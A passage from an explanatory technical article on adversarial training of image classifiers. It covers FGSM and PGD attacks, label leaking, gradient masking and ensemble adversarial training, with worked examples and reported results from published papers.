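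Training that ignores the reaction may also never converge. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) proved this in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* for a game in which the attacker and defender take turns choosing the best response to each other's last move. The result holds even for a linear classifier.

A made-up example with one feature shows how that can happen. Suppose the feature is 0.1 when the label is $+1$ and −0.1 when the label is $-1$, and let $\varepsilon = 0.25$. A classifier trained on clean data gives the feature a positive weight. The attacker then shifts the feature by 0.25 against the label, to −0.15 for $+1$ and 0.15 for $-1$. The feature now has the opposite sign to the label, so the defender's best response is a negative weight. Against a negative weight, the attacker shifts the feature the other way, to 0.35 and −0.35,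 and the best response is a positive weight again.

Balcan and colleagues also proved that their game has a unique pure Nash equilibrium, a pair of non-random strategies that neither side can improve on alone, and that the equilibrium classifier is robust. In the one-feature example, the two sides are at an equilibrium when the attacker shifts the feature by exactly 0.1, to zero, and the classifier gives the feature no weight. FGSM can't make that shift because it uses the whole budget whenever the gradient isn't zero. Real training is less extreme than this example because the defender takes only a small step after each attack, so the weight would hover near zero. But Balcan and colleagues report that adversarial training also failed to converge in their experiments.

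### Two masses, and a cloud

Taken literally, "one attack per input" doesn't describe the 2014 experiments. Their objective gave a weight of $\alpha$ to the clean loss, and that corresponds to

$$p(x'|x) = \alpha\,\delta(x'-x) + (1-\alpha)\,\delta(x'-x_F)$$

This attacker leaves an image alone with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise submits the FGSM version. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the expected loss in the logistic regression example is $0.5 \times 0.44 + 0.5 \times 0.84 = 0.64$. The value 0.5 did not come from an estimate of how often attacks occur, although one could read $\alpha$ as the share of honest inputs. The mixture also uses the same $\alpha$ for every submitter. In the fraud example of Gallego and colleagues, only fraudsters alter their records, so the probability of an attack depends on the class.

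A random start spreads the mass out further. Wong and colleagues add noise $\delta_0$ to the image, compute the gradient at the noisy image, take one step, and clip the total perturbation to the budget:

$$\delta = \Pi\left(\delta_0 + a\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\delta_0, y)\right)\right)$$

A typical step size $a$ is $1.25\varepsilon$. Suppose the noise in each pixel is uniform between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, and that some pixel's gradient is positive wherever the attack starts. The step moves that pixel to the upper limit whenever its noise was above $-0.25\varepsilon$, which happens 62.5% of the time. Otherwise the pixel's total change is uniformly distributed between $0.25\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. If all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image behaved like this, about 1,920 of them would be at the limit after each attack, but which ones would vary from attack to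 attack. The attack is still deterministic once the noise is known, but because the noise is random, the attacked images are spread over many points instead of one.

PGD training with a random start is similar. Mądry and colleagues draw a new starting point each time an image comes up, so over a long run the network trains on many attacked versions of the same image. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) describes this as drawing samples from an implicit attacker distribution and minimising the average loss over them. That distribution depends on $\theta$ too. The paper derives the gradient of its own objective in a form that avoids differentiating through the distribution, which is notoriously unstable, and each update again treats the sampled images as fixed.

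### What the model assumes about the attacker

Each part of the point-mass formula corresponds to an assumption:

| Part of the formula | What it assumes about the attacker |
|---|---|
| $\theta$ | Knows the classifier's exact parameters |
| $y$ | Knows the right label |
| $L$ | Tries to raise the same loss that the defender trains on |
| $\mathrm{sign}$ | Faces a separate limit on each pixel value (an $\ell_\infty$ budget) |
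| $\varepsilon$ | Has this budget and spends all of it on every pixel with a nonzero gradient |
| One gradient, at $x$ | Takes a single step from the unaltered input |
| One delta for every $x$ | Attacks every input and never changes method |

Some of these assumptions, especially full knowledge of the classifier, make the attacker more capable than a real one is likely to be. Gallego and colleagues propose a Bayesian alternative in which the defender is unsure about the attacker and the attacker is unsure about the classifier. Other assumptions make the attacker weaker than a real one, which may take forty steps or try a second method when the first fails. The generous assumptions don't make up for the restrictive ones, because exact knowledge of $\theta$ greatly helps an attacker who searches with it, but this attacker uses it for only a single gradient.

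The perturbation budget allows any point in a box around the image, but when every gradient entry is nonzero, FGSM always produces a corner of that box. Training therefore never uses perturbations from the interior, although an attacker could use them, for example by changing each pixel by half the budget.

The choice of loss matters even for an attacker who searches perfectly. Cevher's (2023) lecture slides, *Adversarial machine learning and generative adversarial networks*, give an example with a picture of a dog and four possible labels. One perturbation makes the classifier wrong, with 49% for the dog and 51% for a cat. Another leaves it right, with 26% for the dog, 24% for the cat and 25% for each of the other two labels. The cross-entropy loss is 0.71 for the first perturbation and 1.35 for the second, so an attacker who maximises cross-entropy picks the second, which doesn't fool the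 classifier. Cevher instead proposes maximising the score of the highest-scoring wrong label minus the score of the right one.

### The worst-case attacker is a point mass too

The min-max objective allows for every attack within the budget, yet it also leads to a point mass. The point mass therefore does not by itself explain the weaknesses of FGSM training, even though real attackers vary.

Fix the classifier, an image and its label. Let $M$ be the highest loss that any allowed perturbation reaches. (There is one, because the loss is continuous and the allowed set is closed and bounded.) Now take any attacker distribution $p$ that submits only allowed inputs. The loss is at most $M$ at every point where $p$ has probability, so

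$$\int L(\theta,x',y)\,p(x'|x)\,dx' \;\le\; \int M\,p(x'|x)\,dx' = M$$

A delta at a perturbation with loss $M$ reaches this bound. Searching over all distributions therefore gains the attacker nothing over searching for one best perturbation:

$$\max_{p}\;\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim p}\left[L(\theta,x',y)\right] = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)$$

Dong, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning*, tried to train against the worst distribution of attacks on each input. The solution to their inner problem collapsed to a Dirac delta, which puts all the probability on a single attack, so their method became ordinary adversarial training. They added an entropy term to prevent this by rewarding spread.

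The proof allows ties. If two perturbations both have loss $M$, any mixture of them is as damaging as either alone. The proof also relies on the attacker in the min-max objective moving last, after seeing the finished classifier. An attacker who had to commit to an attack before seeing the classifier might do better by randomising, because a defender could prepare for a single predictable attack.

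If FGSM training goes wrong against an attacker who can see the classifier, the error is in which perturbation it picks, not in assuming a single attack per input.

### A curve on which FGSM goes the wrong way

One pixel is enough to show how badly placed it can be. Let the perturbation $\delta$ range over $[-1, 1]$, so that $\varepsilon = 1$, and let the loss be

$$L(\delta) = 1 + 0.2\,\delta - \delta^3$$

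The slope is $0.2 - 3\delta^2$. At $\delta = 0$ it is 0.2, which is positive, so FGSM moves to $\delta = 1$. The straight-line approximation predicts a loss of 1.2 there. The actual loss is $1 + 0.2 - 1 = 0.2$, the lowest value on the interval. The highest is at the opposite end, where $L(-1) = 1 - 0.2 + 1 = 1.8$.

Small gradient steps from 0 reach a much higher loss than FGSM but fall far short of the worst case. They stop at $\delta = \sqrt{0.2/3} \approx 0.26$, where the slope is zero and the loss is 1.03. To reach the worst case, gradient ascent has to start to the left of −0.26, where the slope is negative and the steps move $\delta$ to −1. A uniform random start does so with probability $(1 - 0.26)/2$, or about 37%.

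| Attacker | Perturbation | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 0.20 |
| None | 0 | 1.00 |
| Uniform noise | Anywhere in $[-1,1]$ | 1.00 |
| Small gradient steps from 0 | 0.26 | 1.03 |
| Small gradient steps from a uniform random start | −1 (37%) or 0.26 (63%) | 1.32 |
| Worst case | −1 | 1.80 |

Uniform noise gives an average loss of exactly 1.0 because $0.2\delta$ and $-\delta^3$ each average to zero over a symmetric interval. In this example, a spread-out attacker causes five times as much loss as the FGSM point mass, and a well-placed point mass causes more than either.

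In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues suggested viewing adversarial training as minimising an upper bound on the expected loss under uniform noise within the budget. This is correct when the attack finds the true maximum, as FGSM does for logistic regression. It fails on the curve in this example, where the FGSM loss is 0.2, below the expected loss of 1.0 under noise.

As with ReLU networks, the second derivative is zero at the starting point (it equals $-6\delta$, and $\delta = 0$ there), so it does not reveal the mistake. A smaller budget would have prevented it. With $\varepsilon = 0.25$, the whole interval lies between −0.26 and the peak, so the loss rises across it and FGSM finds the true maximum.

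In real networks, Mądry and colleagues found that for small budgets the loss is often linear enough that FGSM's perturbation is close to PGD's, which makes FGSM a reasonable attack to train against. They also found adversarial perturbations that have a negative inner product with the gradient at the original image. Such a perturbation starts out in a direction that lowers the loss, as the move to $\delta = -1$ does on the curve. A cubic in one variable can't show how often a misplaced delta matters in practice, so that has to be tested experimentally.

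### Danskin's theorem and the true maximiser

A misplaced attack gives the defender a misleading loss and can also move the parameters in the wrong direction. The standard justification for updating $\theta$ at an attacked input is Danskin's theorem, which requires that input to maximize the loss over the allowed perturbations.

Let $\phi(\theta) = \max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)$ be the worst-case loss for one image, where $S$ is the set of allowed perturbations. Assume that $S$ is closed and bounded, that $L$ is differentiable in $\theta$, and that its gradient varies continuously with both $\theta$ and $\delta$. Then $\phi$ is continuous, and its rate of change when $\theta$ moves in a direction $h$ is

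$$\phi'(\theta;h) = \max_{\delta\in S^*(\theta)} h^\top\nabla_\theta L(\theta,x+\delta,y)$$

where $S^*(\theta)$ contains every perturbation that reaches the maximum. If there is only one, $\delta^*$, the formula simplifies to $\nabla\phi(\theta) = \nabla_\theta L(\theta,x+\delta^*,y)$. This is the update that adversarial training uses.

The attacker's response drops out of the gradient here for a better reason than in FGSM. When one perturbation gives strictly the highest loss, a small enough change in $\theta$ can't make a distant perturbation overtake it. Small adjustments to the perturbation also gain nothing to first order, because it already maximizes the loss.

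Adding a parameter to the cubic shows what happens at the wrong point. Let

$$L(\theta,\delta) = 1 + (0.2+\theta)\,\delta - \delta^3$$

and start at $\theta = 0$, which gives the original curve. The derivative with respect to $\theta$ is simply $\delta$. At the true maximiser, $\delta = -1$, it is −1, so a step of size 0.1 raises $\theta$ to 0.1 and the worst-case loss falls from 1.8 to 1.7. At the FGSM point, $\delta = 1$, it is +1, and the same step lowers $\theta$ to −0.1. The loss that the defender is watching falls from 0.2 to 0.1, while the worst-case loss rises to 1.9.

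If training continues in this direction, $\theta$ eventually passes −0.2, where the slope at $\delta = 0$ turns negative. FGSM then switches to $\delta = -1$, and its loss jumps from about 0 to about 2. The worst-case loss $\phi$ does not jump, because Danskin's theorem guarantees that it is continuous. It rose steadily to 2 while the FGSM loss was falling, so in this small example the model improved against its training attack without becoming robust.

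PGD doesn't guarantee the true maximiser either, but Mądry and colleagues partly defend its use. If PGD stops at a local peak, one can apply the theorem to a smaller region in which that peak is the highest point. The update then makes progress against an attacker confined to that region. This argument is sound for local peaks, but an FGSM point need not be one. On the cubic it is the bottom of the curve. The only region certain to work is the FGSM point by itself, and for that region the theorem guarantees only that a small enough step lowers the loss at that one input.

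Even with an exact maximiser, a gradient step may not lower the worst-case loss. Mądry and colleagues stated, as a corollary of the theorem, that stepping against the gradient at any maximiser lowers this loss, provided that the gradient isn't zero. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) showed that this is false. Cevher, a co-author, gives a counterexample in the lecture slides. The loss is $\theta\delta$ with $\delta$ in $[-1,1]$, so the worst-case loss is $|\theta|$. At $\theta = 0$ every $\delta$ ties for the maximum, including $\delta = 1$, where the gradient is 1. A step of 0.1 against that gradient takes $\theta$ to −0.1 and raises the worst-case loss from 0 to 0.1. A smaller step also raises it, but by less.

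In the original proof, Mądry and colleagues showed that the worst-case loss rises when $\theta$ moves along the gradient, and wrongly concluded that it must fall when $\theta$ moves the opposite way. At a kink like the one in $|\theta|$, the loss rises in both directions. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes the problem in terms of examples, where a step that makes a model less sensitive to one adversarial version of an input can make it more sensitive to another.

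Exact ties are probably rare in a large network, but near-ties seem to be normal. When Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD, they found perturbations with similar losses that were nearly at right angles to one another. The theorem still holds for a near-tie, but perhaps only for steps too small to make the second-strongest perturbation the strongest, and training step sizes are not chosen to stay within that limit.

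This flaw appears to do only modest harm in practice. Latorre and colleagues built a training method that computes several maximisers and combines them into a direction that does lower the worst-case loss. On CIFAR-10, robustness rose faster early in training than with PGD, and training was more stable. But for networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network, plain PGD training still gave better results. They say that current theory can't explain why.

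## How do networks trained this way fare against stronger attacks, and why?

*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) reported the first large test of one-step training, two years after Goodfellow and colleagues introduced FGSM. It extended the training from small images to ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The trained networks resisted one-step attacks almost completely but had hardly any resistance to multi-step attacks.

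### One-step training on ImageNet

Kurakin and colleagues trained Inception v3, a standard image classifier of the time. In each batch of 32 images, they replaced 16 with attacked versions and gave those a weight of 0.3 in the loss. They drew the budget $\varepsilon$ at random for each attacked image, between 0 and 16 on the 0–255 scale, because networks trained with one fixed $\varepsilon$ resisted only attacks of that size. For each image, their attacker was therefore spread over perturbations with the same signs but different sizes, rather than being strictly a point mass.

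For their main experiments they used a close relative of FGSM that aims at a particular wrong label. The attack finds the label $y_{LL}$ that the network considers least likely, and takes one step that should make this label more likely:

$$x' = x - \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y_{LL})\right)$$

Training on this attack also protected the network against the other one-step attacks tested, including FGSM. It lowered accuracy on clean images only slightly, from 78.4% to 77.6%. The table gives accuracy on attacked images from the ImageNet validation set.

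| Attack at test time | Training | $\varepsilon=2$ | $\varepsilon=4$ | $\varepsilon=8$ | $\varepsilon=16$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step towards the least likely label | Ordinary | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| | One-step adversarial | 73.5% | 74.0% | 74.5% | 73.9% |
| Many steps towards the least likely label | Ordinary | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| | One-step adversarial | 29.1% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
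| Many FGSM steps | Ordinary | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
| | One-step adversarial | 30.0% | 25.2% | 23.5% | 23.2% |

The multi-step attacks changed each pixel value by 1 per step and took 20 steps at $\varepsilon = 16$. Adversarial training raised accuracy by a few percentage points against repeated steps towards the least likely label when $\varepsilon$ was small, but by almost nothing when it was large. The adversarially trained network did slightly worse than the undefended one against repeated FGSM steps.

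Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on multi-step examples, but this gave no robustness and reduced accuracy on clean images. They suggested that much larger networks might be necessary. They took some comfort from how poorly multi-step attacks transferred between networks. At $\varepsilon = 16$, FGSM examples that fooled one undefended network also fooled another 47% to 59% of the time, compared with 9% to 15% for examples made by repeated steps towards the least likely label. They inferred, wrongly as it turned out, that an attacker without access to the parameters would have to rely on one-step attacks, which the trained network seemed to resist.

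### Label leaking

When Kurakin and colleagues used FGSM for both training and testing, the network was more accurate on images attacked with $\varepsilon = 8$ (88.7%) than on clean images (76.6%). They called this effect label leaking. They said an example leaks its label if the network classifies it correctly when the attack uses the true label, but wrongly when the attack doesn't.

They attribute the effect to FGSM's use of the true label. The perturbation depends on that label in a simple and predictable way, so a network can learn to infer the label from the perturbation. The effect disappeared with multi-step attacks, presumably because their perturbations are more varied.

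FGSM can encode the true label in a single pixel. Suppose that a pixel is 0.5 in every image, so it carries no information about the label, and that the network's score for the label $+1$ rises slightly with the pixel's value. With $\varepsilon = 0.25$, FGSM lowers the pixel to 0.25 when the true label is $+1$ and raises it to 0.75 when the true label is $-1$, so the label can be read from this pixel alone.

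A linear classifier can't exploit this for long, because the attack reverses as soon as the pixel's weight changes sign. A network with a curved loss can do better, because its score can increase with the pixel's value near 0.5, which sets the direction of the attack, and still be high at 0.25 and low at 0.75. The gradient at the clean image then points away from the harmful perturbations, much as it did with the cubic loss, where FGSM moved to the lowest point.

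*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay, 2017) reports signs of this in real networks. The paper compares the gradient at a clean CIFAR-10 image with the gradient at its FGSM version. In a network trained on the least-likely-label attack, the correlation between the two became slightly negative for perturbations between 1 and 3 on the 0–255 scale. Moving further along the original gradient then lowers the loss, which helps the classifier.

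That network had never trained on perturbations computed from true labels. Na and colleagues saw the same effect in a deeper network trained the same way, whose accuracy was 92.3% on clean images and 95.2% on FGSM images with $\varepsilon = 16$. They conclude that label leaking is a natural result of one-step adversarial training, whichever label the training attack uses. The test attack still used the true label, so both accounts can be right. Its perturbations depend on that label, and training could change the loss so that they help the network identify it.

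Kurakin and colleagues recommend measuring robustness with a version of FGSM that replaces the true label with the label the network predicts. The perturbation then depends only on the image and the parameters, so it can't add information about the true label. The same replacement works badly in training. A network trained on FGSM with predicted labels had 40.0% accuracy under ordinary FGSM at $\varepsilon = 16$, barely above the 36.7% for an undefended network. Training with perturbations aimed at the least likely label gave 72.2%, and aiming them at a random label gave 72.5%.

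*Gray-box Adversarial Training* (2018) disputes the advice to train on these targeted attacks. In its experiments, FGSM did more damage than either of them to an ordinary network and to networks trained on any of the three attacks. Because training needs strong attacks, the paper uses FGSM despite the risk of label leaking. But all three attacks take a single step, so these comparisons don't show which kind of training holds up against attacks that take many steps.

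Label leaking went unnoticed in 2014 because it is much weaker on MNIST. Kurakin and colleagues re-examined the classifier from "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" and found that it leaked labels on at most 79 of 10,000 test images, far fewer than the number of attacked images it misclassified.

### FGSM-trained networks under PGD

Mądry and colleagues trained networks with FGSM and tested them against PGD. They used two sizes of a residual network (a standard design with shortcut connections between layers) on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale. The wide version had ten times as many filters in most layers as the simple one.

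| Network | Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Ordinary | 92.7% | 27.5% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Simple | FGSM | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Simple | PGD | 79.4% | 51.7% | 47.1% | 43.7% |
| Wide | Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| Wide | FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wide | PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

The wide FGSM-trained network would look almost perfect, and the PGD-trained one mediocre, if FGSM were the only test. But under seven steps of PGD, the FGSM-trained network misclassifies every test image, doing worse than even the undefended network.

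Mądry and colleagues trained a network on MNIST with FGSM at $\varepsilon = 0.3$, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1. It was 92.9% accurate on clean digits, 99.9% accurate under FGSM and 0.0% accurate under 40 steps of PGD. A network with layers of the same sizes, trained on PGD instead, kept at least 89.3% accuracy under every white-box attack they tried at that budget. The architecture was therefore capable of robustness, but FGSM training did not produce it.

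Mądry and colleagues blame label leaking for these networks' weakness against stronger attacks. They argue that FGSM produces a very restricted set of perturbed images and that the network overfits to them. This explanation fits their own networks, which were all more accurate on FGSM images than on clean ones, but it doesn't fit every case.

Vivek and Babu (2020), in *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training*, trained networks on batches that typically mixed clean and FGSM images in equal parts. On CIFAR-10 they saw the same pattern, with 94.0% accuracy on clean images, 98.5% under FGSM and 0.01% under PGD. The networks also failed under PGD on two datasets where FGSM lowered accuracy, as an attack should. On MNIST, accuracy was 99.3% on clean images, 85.9% under FGSM and 4.0% under PGD. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the three figures were 77.1%, 40.5% and 2.8%.

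Network size also affects robustness, but larger networks trained with FGSM still fail against PGD. Mądry and colleagues started with an MNIST network that had two filters in its first layer and four in its second, and kept doubling its size. The smallest networks learned well from clean images, but when trained on PGD examples they assigned every image to the same class. Larger networks reached a lower loss on the attacks they trained against. On CIFAR-10, extra width raised the PGD-trained network's clean accuracy from 79.4% to 87.3% and its accuracy under 20-step PGD by two points. The FGSM-trained network's accuracy under the same attack stayed at zero.

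Kurakin and colleagues found something similar when they varied the number of filters in Inception v3 from half to twice the usual number. With twice the filters, an adversarially trained network was nearly as accurate under one-step attacks as on clean images, but no network they trained came close to that under multi-step attacks. It seems that a network needs enough capacity to fit a strong attack, but that extra capacity can't make up for training on a weak one.

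### Two ways to minimise the one-step loss

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, offered an explanation that doesn't depend on label leaking. One-step training minimises the average of

$$L(\theta, x_F(\theta), y)$$

Because the attacked point $x_F$ depends on the network's parameters, a flexible enough network can bring this average close to zero in two different ways.

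In a robust solution $\theta^*$, no allowed perturbation causes a high loss:

$$L(\theta^*, x_F(\theta^*), y) \;\approx\; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta^*, x+\delta, y) \;\approx\; 0$$

In a degenerate solution, harmful perturbations exist but the one-step attack misses them:

$$L(\theta^*, x_F(\theta^*), y) \;\ll\; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta^*, x+\delta, y)$$

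Training measures only the left-hand side, which is about zero in both cases, so the objective does not favour the robust solution. Tramèr and colleagues compare this to reward hacking, in which a learning system scores well on its formal objective in a way its designer did not intend. The condition is generally called gradient masking, meaning that a model's gradients mislead attacks that use them, although harmful perturbations still exist.

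On MNIST, networks end up in the degenerate solution even though a robust one is available. Tramèr and colleagues point out that over 80% of the pixels in an average digit are fully black or fully white, and only 6% lie between 0.2 and 0.8. If a network first rounds every pixel to black or white, an attacker with a budget of 0.3 can alter no more than that 6%. An ordinary network with this rounding step had an error of at most 11.4% under a multi-step attack.

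PGD training results in much the same solution without help. Mądry and colleagues found that the first layer of their PGD-trained MNIST network used only 3 of its 32 filters, and that each of the three compared pixels with a threshold. FGSM training at the same budget could have produced this simple solution, but the resulting network had no robustness to PGD.

The argument shows that degenerate solutions exist, but not that training must reach one. For that, Tramèr and colleagues relied on measurements.

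### A steep gradient that points the wrong way

For each of 1,000 random test images, they divided the loss reached by the one-step attack by the loss reached by a multi-step attack, and called the result the approximation ratio. It averaged 19% for an ordinary Inception v3 and 7% for the adversarially trained one from "Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale". (They write that the attack gets "within 19%" of the optimum, but the drop to 7% would then mean that the attack worked better on the adversarially trained network.) The true maximum loss may be higher than the multi-step attack found, so the real ratios may be lower.

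They also compared the two perturbations using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average cosine fell from 0.13 to 0.02. If both attacks moved every pixel value by the full budget, a cosine of 0.13 would mean that they agreed on the direction for 56.5% of the values, and 0.02 would mean 51%, compared with 50% expected by chance.

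The average size of the gradient rose from 0.10 in the ordinary network to 0.17 in the adversarially trained one, which is evidence against the simpler explanation that training had flattened the loss around each image. On a flat loss, a one-step attack would gain little, and its direction would be mostly noise. If the loss were flat across the whole budget, no perturbation within that budget could do much harm.

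With a larger gradient, the straight-line approximation generally predicts a larger rise in the loss. The attack still achieved a smaller share of the possible rise, so the loss must bend away from that line within the budget. Tramèr and colleagues plotted the loss around individual images and saw that it curved sharply close to the image, so the slope there was a poor guide to the loss further out.

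They repeated the measurement on MNIST with four architectures. In two convolutional networks, the approximation ratio fell from 17% and 25% to 0%. In a fully connected network, it fell only from 49% to 16%, because the network had stayed close to linear and so had little curvature to weaken the single-step attack. A network that randomly dropped some input pixels during training kept a ratio of 8%, while the same design without that step fell to 1%. Dropping pixels probably makes the attacks in training more varied, but the benefit was small in the other architectures.

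In these experiments, keeping the true label out of the training attack didn't prevent gradient masking, so leaked labels can't be its only cause. On MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues computed FGSM from the predicted label, and the ImageNet network trained on attacks computed from the least likely label.

Vivek and Babu followed a wide residual network during FGSM training on CIFAR-10 and compared its loss under FGSM with its loss under PGD. After 4,000 training iterations the two losses were similar at a budget of 8/255, so FGSM was still about as strong an attack as PGD. From about iteration 8,000, the network's outputs on FGSM images and on multi-step images began to diverge, and by iteration 60,000 the PGD loss was far above the FGSM loss. In PGD training the two losses stayed close throughout. The network's gradients are therefore not masked at first but become masked during FGSM training,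 in some runs quite suddenly.

### The attacks that expose it

If the gradient at the image is misleading, an attacker should do better by getting a direction from somewhere else. Tramèr and colleagues tried two cheap ways to do this. One is a transfer attack from a different network. The other takes a small random step before computing the gradient:

$$x' = x + \alpha r, \qquad x^{\text{adv}} = x' + (\varepsilon-\alpha)\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_{x'} L(\theta, x', y)\right)$$

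Each entry of $r$ is $+1$ or $-1$ at random, and $\alpha = \varepsilon/2$. The ImageNet experiments used the version of the attack that aims at the least likely label, with a budget of 16/256. The table gives error rates, so higher numbers mean a more successful attack. Inception ResNet v2 is a second, larger classifier trained in the same way.

| Attack | Inception v3, ordinary | Inception v3, adversarial | Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | Inception ResNet v2, adversarial |
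|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 22.0% | 19.6% | 19.8% |
| One step, own gradient | 69.6% | 26.6% | 50.7% | 21.4% |
| One step, strongest transfer | 43.8% | 36.3% | 38.0% | 31.0% |
| Random step, then one step | 80.0% | 64.8% | 56.3% | 37.5% |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% | 69.9% | 41.6% |

A one-step attack with full knowledge of the adversarially trained Inception v3 raises its error by less than 5 points over clean images. Perturbations copied from any of the other four networks, which require no knowledge of its parameters, produce an error of about 36%. Against ordinary networks, by contrast, an attack that uses the network's own gradient is much stronger than a copied perturbation.

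The transferred perturbation causes more errors because the target's training did not shape the other network's gradient. That gradient still points towards some of the perturbed images that fool both networks, while the adversarially trained network's own gradient points elsewhere. A white-box attacker can also run a transfer attack, so knowing the parameters can't make an attacker weaker. When a transfer attack causes more errors than a white-box one, the white-box attack must have failed to make full use of the parameters. Goodfellow and colleagues had already reported a mild case in 2014, when transferred examples caused slightly more errors than examples generated from the network itself.

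The random-step attack looks even less promising on paper. Suppose the loss were a straight line with gradient $g$. The total perturbation would be $\alpha r + (\varepsilon-\alpha)\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$, and the loss would rise by

$$\alpha\, g^\top r + (\varepsilon-\alpha)\|g\|_1$$

The random term averages to zero, so with $\alpha = \varepsilon/2$ the expected gain is $\tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon\|g\|_1$, half that of a plain one-step attack. The attacker wastes the other half of the budget because a pixel moves the full $\varepsilon$ only where the random and gradient steps agree, and returns to its original value where they disagree.

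On the adversarially trained Inception v3, this attack raised the error from 26.6% to 64.8%. The random step moves the input out of the small region where the loss is distorted, so the gradient computed afterward gives a better direction for the rest of the budget. Spending half the budget in that direction does more damage than spending all of it in a useless one. The attack also did better on the ordinary networks, though by a smaller margin, which suggests that their losses are somewhat less smooth near the data as well.

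Taking two gradient steps requires one more gradient computation than taking a random step followed by a gradient step. The two-gradient-step attack was stronger on the ordinary Inception v3, as one would expect, but weaker on the adversarially trained version, where it produced an error of 58.3% against 64.8%. For the first step against that network, a random direction was therefore better than the network's own gradient. On the adversarially trained Inception ResNet v2, the two-gradient-step attack was still stronger.

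Training had also weakened the attack itself, in addition to teaching the network to withstand it. Perturbations computed on the ordinary Inception v3 caused a 39.2% error rate on Inception v4, an undefended classifier, while those computed on the adversarially trained version caused 31.1%. If the network had only learned to resist strong perturbations, the ones computed on it should have worked just as well on other networks.

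A random step doesn't always expose the problem, however. In Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, the wide FGSM-trained network was 95.0% accurate under the random-step attack and 95.1% accurate under plain FGSM, so neither attack revealed the weakness. Perhaps the distorted region in that network was larger than the random step. FGSM examples transferred from an ordinary wide network did expose the problem, reducing accuracy to 53.7%, and PGD reduced it to zero.

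### Training on the random-step attack

Because a random step can defeat a masked gradient, Tramèr and colleagues included one when training a network on MNIST. After 100 epochs, the network classified over 90% of the random-step examples correctly, but its accuracy under 20 steps of PGD was 18.0%.

Vivek and Babu ran the same kind of training on a different MNIST network, which reached 29.3% accuracy under 40 steps of PGD and 28.8% under 100. The FGSM-trained MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues tested had a different architecture and got 0.0%. Both networks fall far below the roughly 90% that PGD training achieves.

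The attacker in these experiments was no longer a single point mass, but every attacked image still came from one gradient of the network being trained. Training could still change the network's loss so that these gradients produced weak attacks. Starting the attack at a random point made this harder but did not prevent it.

### Ensemble adversarial training

Tramèr and colleagues instead reduced the network's influence over the attacks it trains on, because that influence makes the degenerate solution possible. Their method, ensemble adversarial training, computes some of the attacked images on other networks that are already trained and stay fixed. Adversarial examples transfer between networks, so these perturbations are reasonably harmful to the new network too, and nothing it learns can weaken them.

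In each batch, half of the images stay clean. For the other half, the training loop picks at random either the current network or one of the fixed ones and computes a one-step attack on it. With two fixed networks and a given $\varepsilon$, the attacker distribution for one image is

$$p(x'|x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta(x'-x) + \tfrac{1}{6}\,\delta(x'-x_\theta) + \tfrac{1}{6}\,\delta(x'-x_1) + \tfrac{1}{6}\,\delta(x'-x_2)$$

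where $x_\theta$ is the attack on the current network and $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the attacks on the fixed ones. Only $x_\theta$ moves when the parameters change. A developer can compute the other two once, before training starts, which makes each batch cheaper on average. Training took longer to converge, though, at 280 epochs against 187 for the earlier Inception v3.

Tramèr and colleagues tested the method with 20 transfer attacks, some single-step and some multi-step, from networks not used in training. The last column of the table gives the error under the most damaging attack.

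| Network | Training | Clean error | One step, own gradient | Worst transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | Ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3 | One-step adversarial | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Inception v3 | Ensemble, two fixed networks | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception v3 | Ensemble, three fixed networks | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | Ordinary | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
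| Inception ResNet v2 | One-step adversarial | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | Ensemble, two fixed networks | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

Error under transfer attacks fell by about 7 points in both architectures. A third fixed network added little, which suggests that the benefit comes mainly from keeping the source of the attacks fixed and less from varying it. The networks became more vulnerable to one-step attacks on their own gradients, partly because they had trained on fewer such attacks.

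The method did well against attackers who couldn't see the network. In a 2017 competition on adversarial examples, the ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 came first among 70 defences in the first development round, with an average accuracy of 95.3% on attacked images. The defence that won the final round also averaged 95.3%, but some attacks reduced its accuracy to 11.8%. The best worst-case accuracy was 53.6%, from a team that randomly perturbed each image before passing it to the ensemble-trained network.

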